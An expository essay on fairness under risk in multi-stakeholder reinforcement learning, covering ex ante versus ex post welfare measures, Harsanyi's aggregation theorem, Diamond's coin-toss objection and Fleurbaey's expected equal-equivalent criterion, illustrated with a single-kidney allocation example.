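# Fairness to affected parties and the limits of expected reward

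## Expected reward, affected parties and two ways to measure fairness under risk

In reinforcement learning, an AI system receives a number, called the reward, after each action, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward it can expect. Such systems often make decisions that affect several people at once, such as which patients a health programme contacts, how a network divides its capacity, or whose preferences a chatbot's answers follow. Their designers must decide what the reward should be when those people's interests conflict, and whether any single expected total can measure how fairly they are treated.

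Economists and philosophers have debated a similar problem about governments since the 1950s. A government often has to choose a policy before anyone knows how it will turn out. It can judge the policy by the prospects it gives each person beforehand (ex ante), or by how the results will be distributed across people once the uncertainty is resolved (ex post). The two approaches can lead to different choices because they average over chance and combine people's interests in different orders.

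### Rewards, policies and lotteries

At each step of a run, an agent receives an observation and takes an action. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run. A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability for each action. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lets the policy depend on everything that has happened so far in the run, and lets the probability of each possible next observation depend on it too.

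A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over histories. The probability of a history is the probability of its first observation, times the probability that the policy then picks its first action, times the probability of its second observation given what came before, and so on to the end. Decision theorists call any probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery. The randomness can come from the environment or the policy. A policy that always orders the same treatment leads to a lottery if the treatment sometimes fails, and so does a policy that picks at random between two treatments that always work.

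The return of a history is the sum of its rewards. For example, a warehouse robot might receive 1 for each parcel it delivers and −3 each time someone has to rescue it with a flat battery. A run with five parcels and one rescue would then have a return of 2. Many systems also discount rewards, so that later ones count for less. The expected return of a policy is the average return over its possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. A policy with a 90% chance of a return of 10 and a 10% chance of −20 has an expected return of 7.

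Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. This conjecture, known as the reward hypothesis, holds only under certain conditions on preferences, which Bowling and colleagues work out. If it always held, a reward function could express fair treatment, if fair treatment is a goal.

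### The axioms behind expected utility

The usual justification for ranking lotteries by an expected value is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They showed that if someone compares lotteries two at a time, and the comparisons meet four conditions, or axioms, then numbers can be assigned to the outcomes so that ranking the lotteries by the expected value of those numbers matches the comparisons.

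- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. They may be equally good, but they are never simply incomparable.
- Transitivity: if lottery A ranks no lower than B, and B ranks no lower than C, then A ranks no lower than C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in value, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, mixing each with the same third option in the same proportion does not change this.

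Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with snacks. A person who prefers an apple to a banana chooses between two coins with the same weighting. The first coin gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Independence requires this person to choose the first coin, however the coins are weighted, because the choice makes no difference on tails and the first coin gives the fruit the person prefers on heads.

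The theorem states that comparisons meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, such that the better of two lotteries is always the one with the higher expected utility. The independence axiom makes a lottery's value a weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. In the snack example, the chocolate term is the same in both coins' expected utilities, so it cancels and the comparison depends only on the fruit. Because a lottery's value is an average, a lottery can never be better than its best possible outcome.

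These axioms are open to dispute. Bowling and colleagues recall that people at first found independence an unlikely axiom, which made them sceptical of the theorem. Some also doubt completeness, because values such as justice and mercy may not be comparable. Of the four axioms, independence matters most for fairness, because it determines what choosing at random can add to the value of the possible outcomes.

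### One utility for each stakeholder

A stakeholder is a person or group whose interests a decision affects. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, give each stakeholder a separate reward function, so each history ends with one return per stakeholder. One application is a health programme with a limited budget, whose staff can reach only some enrollees at each step. Different policies bring different gains to older and younger people, and to people with more and less schooling.

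A welfare function W turns each policy's list of utilities into a single score so that policies can be compared. The utilitarian function is the sum of the utilities. The egalitarian function is the minimum, which scores a group by its worst-off member. The product, which economists call Nash welfare after John Nash, lies between the two. For example, the sum is higher for a list of 9 and 1 than for a list of 4 and 4 (10 against 8), but the minimum and the product are both higher for the equal list (4 against 1 and 16 against 9).

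Kim and colleagues place all three in one family, with a parameter p that sets how much the worst-off count. At p = 1 the measure is the average, which ranks lists as the sum does. At p = 0 it is the product, with a root taken to bring it back to the scale of a single utility. As p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. The lower p is, the more the worst-off count, and a small change in p can sometimes produce a very different policy. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts another common measure, the generalised Gini function, which orders people from worst-off to best-off and takes a weighted sum, with heavier weights for those who are worse off.

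All of these functions require utilities to be comparable between people, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not establish. The theorem lets the zero and the unit of each person's utility be chosen freely, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding two people's utilities requires a unit to mean the same for both, and taking the minimum requires their levels to be comparable. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, assumes that utilities are comparable in this way, as does most of the work on fairness under risk. This is a strong assumption, but without it we could not say that two patients have equal need.

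### One kidney and two patients

Two patients, A and B, have equal need of a kidney, and the hospital has one. The kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and a patient who goes without gets 0. These utilities cover treatment only; they put no value on having had a chance. The hospital has three options:

- G: give the kidney to A.
- C: toss a fair coin for it.
- S: take a gamble in which both patients are treated or neither is, with equal probability. The hospital might, for example, trade its kidney into an exchange that sends back either two kidneys or none.

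G involves no chance. In C the chance comes from the hospital's own policy, and in S it comes from the environment. Economists have used this three-way comparison for decades. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) sets it out for two people and credits it to the philosopher John Broome and to a 1997 paper by Ben Porath and colleagues. *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004) presents the same three cases as social policies.

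| Option | Possible outcomes (A, B) | Expected utilities (A, B) | Expected sum | Minimum of the expected utilities | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | (1, 0) for certain | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (1, 0) or (0, 1), equally likely | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| S | (1, 1) or (0, 0), equally likely | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns use the same welfare function, the minimum, and differ only in when they apply it. The first of them gives the lower of the two patients' expected utilities. Under C both patients have an even chance, so the score is 0.5. The last column takes the lower utility in each outcome and then averages across outcomes. Under C one patient always goes without, so the lower utility is 0 in both outcomes and the average is 0. Under S the lower utility is 1 half of the time and 0 the other half, so the average is 0.5.

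Here u is the list of utilities and E is the average over chance. Ex ante fairness, measured by W(E[u]), is fairness in the chances or expected utilities people have before the uncertainty is resolved. Ex post fairness, measured by E[W(u)], is fairness in how the actual outcomes are spread across people. Hayashi and Lombardi (2016) make the same distinction in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*. Their ex ante approach computes individuals' expected utilities and then applies an egalitarian criterion to them, while their ex post approach applies the criterion in each possible state of the world before accounting for the uncertainty.

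When W is the sum, the order makes no difference, because the expectation of a sum always equals the sum of the expectations. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) uses this to show that total welfare is the same ex ante and ex post for every allocation. A utilitarian therefore never has to choose between the two measures, and Harsanyi's theorem turns that agreement into an argument for utilitarianism. The same equality explains why the expected-sum column reads 1, 1, 1, which means that the sum does not distinguish between the three options.

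The minimum can, but each order of operations fails to separate one pair. The ex ante measure ranks C and S equally, above G, while the ex post measure ranks S above C and G, which it treats as equal. Fleurbaey's 2006 paper reports the intuition that G is worse than C, because A is favoured from the start, and that C is worse than S, because C is sure to leave one person with nothing while the other has everything. Someone who shares that intuition cannot accept either measure as a complete account of fairness.

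The minimum of the expected utilities is higher than the expected minimum unless the same person is worst off (or tied for worst off) in every outcome. Under G that person is B, but under C who is worst off depends on the coin, which causes the 0.5 gap between the columns.

*Fair Division of Lotteries* proves that an allocation which maximises Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, ex ante also maximises it ex post when the allocation is fixed and the utilities from it are random. This agreement does not extend to every kind of chance. In the kidney example, the product of the expected utilities under C is 0.25 but the expected product is 0, because the toss gives one patient the kidney and the other nothing.

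### Where the order of operations matters

The two measures can give opposite verdicts on an ordinary public policy. Gajdos and Maurin imagine a country with two sectors of equal size, each paying $1,000 a month. If the government opens the country to trade, wages in the first sector stay the same, and wages in the second become $1,500 or $600, depending on foreign demand. Gajdos and Maurin don't specify the probabilities, but at even odds the expected wage in the second sector rises to $1,050 and nobody's expected wage falls, so trade looks harmless or better ex ante. But the expected wage in whichever sector ends up worse paid falls from $1,000 to $800, so a government that takes the ex post view and cares most about the worst-off would keep the borders closed. Gajdos and Maurin quote the economist Roger Myerson, who concluded from cases of this kind that a collective decision requires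 both a welfare function and a choice of whether to apply it before or after the uncertainty is resolved.

Existing institutions do not settle the matter either. A randomised medical trial treats its participants equally ex ante, since each has the same chance of getting the new drug, but unequally ex post, since only some of them get it. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) cites the wide acceptance of such trials as evidence that society will sometimes accept ex ante equality without ex post equality. It adds that medical ethics allows randomisation only when nobody can tell beforehand which treatment is better. That limits what trials can show about the kidney case, where everybody knows which outcome is better for a patient. The paper also notes that some economists have reported the view that an ex ante criterion is unacceptable in taxation, and perhaps unconstitutional.

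Reinforcement learning researchers reached the same two formulas by a different route and use different names for them. Scalarised expected returns (SER) is the ex ante measure, which averages the list of returns and then applies W. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) is the ex post measure. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) explain the choice between them by how often the policy runs. SER suits a company that processes many videos every day and cares about average power use and average delay, while ESR suits a patient who will have a treatment once and cares about how that one course turns out.

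Frequent use of a policy supports the ex ante measure of fairness only when the policy affects the same people repeatedly. If the same two people toss a coin every day for some small good, each will have won about half of the tosses after a year, so equal chances will have produced roughly equal totals. But if a hospital tosses a coin for different patients each day, later tosses do not compensate the patients who lost earlier ones.

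*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* favours the ex ante measure for a different reason. It argues that maximising expected welfare, as earlier work did, cannot ensure fairness because the welfare function is not linear. But non-linearity shows only that the two measures can differ, not which of them is fair. By the ex post measure, the earlier work was right to apply the welfare function before taking the expectation.

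Ex post also has a stricter meaning in much of the literature on dividing goods, where an allocation is fair ex post only if it is fair in every possible outcome. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a study of where to place public facilities, instead compares the highest expected cost that any person bears with the expected value of the highest cost. These measures match the last two columns of the kidney table, with costs in place of benefits. A third usage refers to the probability of a fair outcome. *Fair Division of Lotteries* describes an allocation that is not envy-free on expected values, meaning that someone would prefer another person's share, but that has a 0.99 probability of being envy-free once the actual values are known.

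### What an expected reward averages

An agent that maximises expected return ranks policies by assigning each history a number and averaging the numbers. The ex post measure has this form, and its number for each history is W applied to the list of returns at the end. The ex ante measure averages the returns first and then applies W, so it cannot be computed from any single history. Under C, each of the two possible histories has a minimum of 0, but the policy that mixes them scores 0.5 on the ex ante measure. This measure can therefore rank a lottery above every one of its outcomes, which an expected utility over those outcomes cannot do.

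Even the ex post measure cannot be used directly as a reward, because rewards arrive one step at a time and W is computed from totals. Suppose A receives a good worth 1 on Monday and B receives the same on Tuesday. The minimum of their totals is 1. An agent that scored each day by its own minimum and added up the scores would get 0, since on each day one of them received nothing. Mertens and colleagues treat this day-by-day scoring as a third criterion, distinct from SER and ESR, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses it by default. The remaining questions are which of the two measures of fairness an expected reward can represent, and how much of the past the reward would have to take into account to do so.

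## Harsanyi's argument for adding up expected utilities, and Diamond's objection

The sum of people's utilities is the same whether one adds before or after averaging over chance. Utilitarians recommended adding up people's wellbeing long before anyone studied this property, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds almost nothing in Jeremy Bentham or John Stuart Mill to justify adding over other ways of combining people's interests. The economist John Harsanyi offered a justification based on choice under risk. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he argued that anyone who accepts three premises must rank options by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities.

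### Three premises and a weighted sum

Each person in a group has a ranking of lotteries, from best to worst for that person. The group also has one social ranking of the same lotteries. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem makes three assumptions about these rankings:

- Individual rationality: each person's ranking satisfies the four axioms of expected utility theory.
- Social rationality: the social ranking satisfies the same axioms.
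- Ex Ante Pareto: if everyone's own prospect is at least as good under one option as under another, that option is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The utilities come from the first premise, because von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose ranking satisfies the axioms has a utility function. Real people often violate the axioms, as Epstein and Segal acknowledge in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), and sometimes for good reason. For example, people who may be drafted into the army by lottery have to make plans before the draw, so they can reasonably care about when they learn the result as well as what it is.

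The second premise treats society, or whoever chooses on its behalf, as a single rational decision-maker. An agent that maximises expected return satisfies this premise because it ranks policies by the expected value of a number.

The third premise ties the social ranking to the individual ones. Harsanyi thought it expressed an individualism that leaves no room for "the separate interests of a superindividual state". His 1955 version was weaker and required only that society be indifferent whenever every individual is. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) points out that the weaker version still produces a weighted sum, but some people's weights could be zero or negative. The stronger version makes every weight positive.

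The proof combines two consequences of these premises. The first is that social utility depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so by Ex Ante Pareto they are equally good overall. We can therefore write social utility as W(u), where u is this list.

The second consequence is that social utility is linear in probabilities, because it is an expected value. The social utility of a coin toss between two lotteries is the average of the lotteries' social utilities, and each person's expected utility from the toss is the average of that person's expected utilities from the two lotteries. So W of the average of two lists must equal the average of W for each list, and the same holds for any other odds. W therefore cannot curve, and for two people it must have the form W(u) = w_A u_A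 + w_B u_B plus a constant. The constant does not affect the ranking because it is the same for every option.

The kidney case shows where the adding comes from. Option C tosses a coin for the kidney, and option S treats both patients or neither with equal probability. Each patient has a 50% chance of treatment either way, so Ex Ante Pareto makes C and S equally good. Let V be the social utility of an outcome, and let V(0, 0) = 0. Since the social ranking follows expected utility,

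0.5 V(1, 1) + 0.5 V(0, 0) = 0.5 V(1, 0) + 0.5 V(0, 1),

and therefore V(1, 1) = V(1, 0) + V(0, 1). The social value of treating both patients is exactly the value of treating A alone plus the value of treating B alone.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the same step, with fruit in place of kidneys, to cover outcomes of intermediate value. Suppose a drug is worth 0.6 to A, meaning it is as good for A as a 60% chance of the kidney. If B gets nothing either way, the drug and the 60% chance must be equally good overall, so the social utility of giving A the drug is 0.6 × V(1, 0). If another drug is worth 0.3 to B, giving B that drug alone has a social utility of 0.3 × V(0, 1). A coin toss between giving both drugs and giving neither offers each patient the same prospect as a coin toss over which patient gets their drug, so the social utility of giving both drugs is 0.6 × V(1, 0) + 0.3 × V(0, 1).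 The weights in this sum, V(1, 0) and V(0, 1), are the social utilities of giving the kidney to A alone and to B alone.

This version of the proof assumes that any outcome for A can occur together with any outcome for B. Harsanyi made the same assumption without stating it, as the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. Other proofs don't need it, though the weights may then not be unique. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) proves the theorem within a different version of expected utility theory.

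A more serious limit is that the theorem uses one set of probabilities for everyone. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe a later objection that the theorem does not extend well to Leonard Savage's theory, which economists regard as the standard account of uncertainty and in which probabilities express a person's own beliefs. When beliefs differ, two people may both welcome a bet because each is sure of winning it. Their agreement is then a poor reason to think that the bet is good for the pair.

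When people do agree on probabilities, a welfare function that favours equality of utilities must violate one of the three premises. The expected minimum, which measures ex post fairness, violates Ex Ante Pareto. Suppose the hospital can choose a worse version of S, a gamble that treats both patients with probability 0.4 and otherwise treats neither. The coin toss is better for both patients because it gives each a 50% chance of treatment, but the expected minimum is 0.4 for the gamble and 0 for the toss. The minimum of the expected utilities, which measures ex ante fairness, always ranks an option higher if it improves everyone's prospects. But it violates social rationality because it ranks the coin toss above both of the toss's possible outcomes.

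### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had reached a similar conclusion by another route in 1953. He imagined an observer who chooses between social arrangements with an equal chance of turning out to be any member of society. Mongin (2001) notes in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* that the economist William Vickrey had proposed much the same idea in 1945. In Harsanyi's later version, the observer takes on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances, and so judges each person's prospects as that person would. An observer who maximises expected utility then ranks arrangements by the average of everyone's expected utilities. For a fixed population, ranking by the sum gives the same order.

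In the kidney case, the observer has an equal chance of being A or B. If the hospital gives the kidney to A, the observer has a 50% chance of getting it, because they get it only if they are A. If the hospital tosses a coin, the observer has a 50% chance whichever patient they are. The observer is therefore indifferent between giving the kidney to A and tossing a coin.

The aggregation theorem concerns risks that people really face, and Ex Ante Pareto makes the social ranking reflect their interests. The impartial observer argument relies instead on an imaginary risk. The observer is equally likely to be anyone, so everyone gets the same weight.

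The assumption of an equal chance is also a weak point. Mongin separates two steps in Harsanyi's reasoning, from impartiality to ignorance and from ignorance to equal probabilities, and finds neither logically compelling. The philosopher John Rawls accepted that principles of justice should come from a choice made in ignorance, but rejected the use of probabilities there and concluded that society should give priority to the worst-off. Mongin adds that different observers might compare the same two lives differently and so arrive at different weighted sums.

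Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, point out that Harsanyi also assumed that the imaginary lottery over who one will be is equivalent to a real lottery over what happens to people. An observer who thinks that real chances matter more than "accidents of birth" can prefer the coin toss and still satisfy independence for each kind of lottery separately. Harsanyi's argument therefore cannot show that a fair chance has no value, because it rests on the assumption that a person's real chance of the kidney is no better than an observer's imaginary chance of having been the person who gets it.

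### What the theorem leaves open

The aggregation theorem does not determine how much weight each person gets. A social ranking can give A three times B's weight and still satisfy all three premises, in which case A would get the kidney every time. To rule this out, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. Treating A alone is then as good as treating B alone, so the two patients have equal weights.

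Impartiality requires comparing different people's utilities, and philosophers disagree about how the theorem relates to such comparisons. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite John Broome's view that the theorem presupposes them and Richard Jeffrey's view that they follow from it. They agree with Harsanyi that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. It shows only that a decision-maker who satisfies the premises must act as if comparing people's utilities. Since each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, multiplying A's utilities by ten and dividing A's weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged. A weight therefore has no ethical meaning until someone decides how different people's scales correspond. Developers also face this decision when they train one model on the preferences of people who disagree.

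The best-known dispute is about what the theorem adds up. As *Lessons from economics* explains, economists use the word "utility" both for a person's wellbeing and for a number that represents a person's preferences. Utilitarianism is a view about the sum of wellbeing, while Harsanyi's utilities represent rankings of lotteries. The economist Amartya Sen objected that these utilities need not match wellbeing. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) quote him as calling the aggregation theorem "primarily a representation theorem", meaning a mathematical result about how a ranking can be written, not an argument for utilitarianism. Weymark (1991) took up the criticism in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, and Greaves describes the criticism as the dominant view.

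Suppose wellbeing can be measured independently of utility, and each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. If two people each have a wellbeing of 5, their utilities sum to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other 0, the sum is about 3.2, although total wellbeing is 10 in both cases. Ranking by total utility therefore ranks the equal outcome higher. Such a ranking is prioritarian, meaning that a gain in wellbeing matters more the worse off its recipient is, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises.

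The theorem still limits prioritarians, because under Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, the social ranking must be as averse to inequality in wellbeing as individuals are to risk in it. A person with a square-root utility function, for example, is risk-averse and would rather have a wellbeing of 5 for certain than an even chance of 10 or 0. Getting to utilitarianism also requires the premise that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected wellbeing is higher. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this Bernoulli's hypothesis and report Broome's view that it is implausible at first sight. It implies that keeping one's present wellbeing is no better than an even gamble between doubling it and losing it all.

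Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether wellbeing had a definite scale before decision theory provided one. People could say that one life was better than another, but "twice as good" had no settled meaning, just as a box "twice the size" of another could have twice the height or twice the volume. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague term a precise meaning and showed that utilitarianism is true on that meaning, rather than confusing two known quantities.

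This answers the charge of confusion well, but there are other scales. Health economists, for example, measure a state of health by how many years in that state are as good as one year in full health. This method assumes the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years, which is also open to dispute. Someone who prefers such a scale can accept the theorem and still reject Harsanyi's description of its conclusion.

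The choice of scale does not affect the kidney case. The two patients have equal need, so the sum contains the same two utilities whoever gets the kidney, whether utility is the patient's wellbeing, its square root or some other function of it. Giving the kidney to A therefore has the same expected sum as tossing a coin.

### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond published a two-page comment on Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. It concerns a society of two people and one good that they cannot divide. The government can give the good to A or toss a coin for it. Diamond thought the coin toss better because it gives B what he called a "fair shake". Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, apply his example to a single kidney and set out the result of each option according to how the coin lands:

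| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| C: toss a coin | A gets the kidney | B gets the kidney |
| G: give it to A | A gets the kidney | A gets the kidney |

Diamond objects to social rationality, specifically to the independence axiom for the social ranking. He does not challenge individual rationality or Ex Ante Pareto. Ex Ante Pareto does not rank G and C, because A's prospect is better under G and B's is better under C. Epstein and Segal summarise his complaint, which Sen shared, as the claim that under independence only final states matter, not how society reaches them. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, also traces this line of criticism to Diamond.

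Suppose that treating A alone and treating B alone are equally good. Mixing each option with a 50% chance of treating A alone gives two lotteries. The first treats A for certain, which is G, and the second treats each patient with probability 0.5, which is C. By independence, mixing two equally good options with the same third option cannot make one better than the other, so G and C are equally good.

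Bradley and Stefánsson show that Diamond's judgement also conflicts with State Dominance, the principle that if one option's outcome is at least as good as another's however chance turns out, then that option is at least as good overall. On heads the two options have the same result, and on tails their results are equally good, so by State Dominance C is no better than G. Diamond's judgement therefore conflicts with every theory, utilitarian or not, that scores each outcome without regard to its probability and then combines the scores in a way that respects State Dominance. The expected minimum is one such theory.

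Harsanyi also endorsed an argument for adding up utilities that does not involve risk, which Marcus Fleming had published in 1952. Suppose the ranking of two outcomes that differ only for two people never depends on how everyone else is doing. If there are at least three people and some technical conditions hold, the value of an outcome is then a sum of terms, one for each person. Diamond's objection does not affect this argument. But the argument is only about how to rank outcomes, so it doesn't show whether tossing the coin is better than giving the kidney to A.

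### Why an expected value cannot favour the toss over both outcomes

The conflict does not depend on how anyone chooses the utilities. Let V give any number to each outcome, and let p be the probability that A gets the kidney. The expected value of the lottery is

p V(1, 0) + (1 − p) V(0, 1).

This is a weighted average of the values of the two outcomes, so C cannot be better than both. With a fair coin, the value of C is halfway between those two values.

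Expected utility over who gets the kidney therefore cannot represent a strict preference for the coin toss over giving the kidney to either patient outright. This holds whether V includes weights for the patients, a penalty for inequality or any other function of the final distribution. The proof would not apply if V also depended on whether the patients had been given a fair chance, a possibility that Broome developed.

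As a defender of expected utility might point out, the theory permits the coin toss when the two outcomes are equally good, because the toss is then as good as either of them. But it permits the toss only in that case. Suppose the kidney is worth 1.01 to A and 1 to B. With equal weights, the toss has an expected value of 1.005, so the hospital must give the kidney to A. Someone who thinks B deserves a chance is unlikely to change their mind because A would gain 1% more. Changing the weights could restore the tie, but another small difference would break it again.

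### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi (1975), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, answered his critics by arguing that welfare economists have no special exemption from Bayesian rationality, by which he meant maximising expected utility. He held that this standard applies to public decisions as much as to private ones. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, called its postulates "absolutely inescapable" criteria for policy decisions. He relied in particular on the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. Roughly, when two options have the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect the choice between them. In the kidney case, the options differ only if the coin lands tails, when one patient gets the kidney instead of another with equal need, so on this principle neither option is better.

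Diamond's supporters can reply that this reasoning overlooks the even chance of winning that C gave the patient who loses on tails. The patient had that chance only because of what would have happened on heads. If the case for the sure-thing principle is that it seems compelling, the kidney example counts against it, because many people find the opposite judgement compelling there. Harsanyi needs an independent reason to think they are mistaken.

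He offered one in the same 1975 paper. He doubted that lotteries promote fairness, but argued that even if they did, official ones would be unnecessary because "the great biological lottery produced by nature" has already distributed people's advantages by chance. Epstein and Segal report that one of his examples is a policy of using genetic engineering to redistribute genes at random. Hardly anyone thinks this would be fairer than leaving people with the genes they were born with.

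Epstein and Segal accept the judgement about genes but not the conclusion. In their theory, which drops independence for the social ranking, chance is valuable whether it comes from nature or from an official. Once nature has given everyone a chance, a second draw adds nothing and may do harm. They also use this kind of example against utilitarianism. Suppose organ transplants were free of risk and cost. When someone's kidneys failed, society could do nothing, or it could pick a person at random and force the two to exchange organs. The sum of utilities is the same either way, so a utilitarian must be indifferent, but most people would find the forced exchange much worse. Costless surgery is an artificial assumption, but no more so than random gene redistribution.

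Harsanyi's defenders have a more practical explanation of why lotteries seem fair, which is that they prevent favouritism. After an American shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. At his trial, Judge Baldwin said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because nothing else could "guard against partiality and oppression". Epstein and Segal separate this reason from fairness itself. An expected utility maximiser can fully accept it. If officials who choose patients sometimes take bribes or help their friends, a rule of tossing coins has higher expected utility than a rule of trusting the officials, because it leads to better outcomes over time.

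We can test whether this explains the kidney case by removing the possibility of favouritism. Suppose a fixed rule that nobody can alter selects the patient, everyone has known for years that it would select A over B, and tossing a coin instead would not affect anyone's trust in the hospital. The toss then has no practical advantage, so on Harsanyi's view it is exactly as good as following the rule. Yet B can still object that A was certain to get the kidney although their needs were equal. Anyone who finds this objection reasonable values the chance for some reason other than preventing corruption.

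Harsanyi could say that the objection comes from a habit of thought formed in ordinary cases, where a predictable winner usually means someone has cheated. That may be true of some people, but explaining their judgement does not show that it is wrong. He could also return to the natural lottery. If the rule selects the lower patient number, and the hospital gave out numbers in an order nobody could predict, then B once had an even chance, and a coin toss seems much less necessary. The reply is persuasive here because the earlier draw was between these two patients on equal terms.

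This reasoning is less persuasive when the rule follows an inherited advantage. If the hospital always favours descendants of its founders, B could in some sense have been born into that family, but few people would call this a fair chance at the kidney. By the same reasoning, a hereditary aristocracy would give everyone a fair chance at a title. Utilitarians can oppose aristocracy because of its effects, but that objection does not apply to the kidney case, where the total benefit is the same whoever is treated.

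## Fair chances and fair outcomes as rival measures

Anyone who wants a welfare measure that favours equality of utilities has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Defenders of fair outcomes give up Ex Ante Pareto and keep social rationality, while defenders of fair chances keep Ex Ante Pareto and, like Diamond, drop independence for the social ranking. Economists have turned each choice into a theory with its own formula, and each formula has some implications that are hard to accept.

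### Fair outcomes and the equal equivalent

Fleurbaey builds a theory of fair outcomes on a single number for each distribution of utilities. The equal equivalent of a distribution is the level of utility that would be exactly as good overall if everyone had it. His criterion ranks options by the expected value of this number, and he calls it the expected equally-distributed equivalent. One family of formulas for it is

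e(u) = φ⁻¹( (φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)) / n ),

where φ is an increasing function that flattens out as utility rises. If φ is the square root and two people have utilities of 10 and 0, the average of the square roots is about 1.58, and squaring it gives an equal equivalent of 2.5. If φ is a straight line, e is the average and the criterion is utilitarian. At the other extreme, e is the minimum, and the criterion is the expected minimum from the kidney table.

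Converting the average back into a utility can change which option ranks higher. Many economists who favour fair outcomes skip this step and take the expected value of the sum of φ(u) across people. Suppose a gamble gives everyone 10 or everyone 0, with equal probability, and the alternative gives everyone 4. Each person's expected utility is 5 under the gamble, so everyone prefers it, and it can't produce any inequality. But the average square root is 1.58 under the gamble and 2 under the alternative, so the sum ranks the alternative higher, against everyone's preference and with no fairness reason for doing so. With the conversion, the gamble scores 5 and the alternative scores 4.

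Fleurbaey proves that, for continuous rankings, only criteria of his kind satisfy State Dominance, which Diamond's preference for the coin toss violates, and two further conditions:

- Pareto for equal risk: if everyone always ends up equally well off under both options, the option with the higher expected utility is better.
- Pareto without risk: if neither option involves chance and everyone is better off under one of them, that one is better.

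The proof replaces each outcome of an option with its equal equivalent. By State Dominance, this leaves the option as good as before. Everyone is now equally well off in each outcome, so Pareto for equal risk ranks the option by expected utility, which is the expected equal equivalent. The social ranking uses expected value because individuals judge their own risks that way, not because the theorem assumes independence for the social ranking.

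### What a fully informed planner would choose

Fleurbaey defends State Dominance by imagining an adviser who shares the planner's values and knows how every uncertainty will turn out. A planner who could hear this adviser's recommendation should follow it. When one option has the better outcome in every case, the planner can work out the recommendation without knowing which case is real.

In his 2006 paper, Fleurbaey uses similar reasoning against Diamond's preference for the coin toss. Suppose the hospital selects the patient with a device that has a name written on it. Using a device marked A is the same as giving the kidney to A, and an impartial hospital should think a device marked B equally good. Since the name makes no difference when the staff can read it, covering it should make no difference either. Fleurbaey compares a coin to a device with a covered name, because the throw already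 determines how the coin lands. Even with a truly random device, the hospital knows that one patient will win and the other will lose, and which one wins doesn't matter to an impartial hospital.

Diamond's supporters can reject the step from the case where the name is readable to the case where it is covered, because that step applies State Dominance, the principle they dispute. Fleurbaey also concedes that the toss is better if A would otherwise win because she is "the niece of the king's butler". To make the two options plausibly equal, he adds that an earlier coin toss had selected A. But then B has already had a fair chance, which he did not have in Diamond's example. In his 2009 paper, Fleurbaey is more cautious and applies the criterion only where the utilities include everything relevant, or where the options are equally fair as procedures.

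His argument against Ex Ante Pareto is stronger. Suppose a planner can either toss a coin to decide which of two people gets a prize worth 4, or give each of them 2 for certain. Beforehand, both people are indifferent. If they knew how the coin would land, one would prefer the toss and the other the certain 2, so their shared indifference depends on not knowing the result. Economists usually give people's informed preferences priority over their uninformed ones. The planner doesn't know who will lose but knows that someone will, and can choose what that person would want if informed. If both people would win or lose together, nobody can tell what they would want if informed, and the planner should follow their expected utilities.

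### The cost of overruling everyone

Suppose the hospital could forgo the kidney and give both patients a drug that is worth 0.4 to each of them for certain. The expected minimum is 0.4 for the drug and 0 for the coin toss, so this measure ranks the drug higher. Yet each patient has an expected utility of 0.5 under the toss, so both would ask for it, and a hospital that followed the measure would refuse. The measure would rank even a drug worth 0.01 to each patient above the toss.

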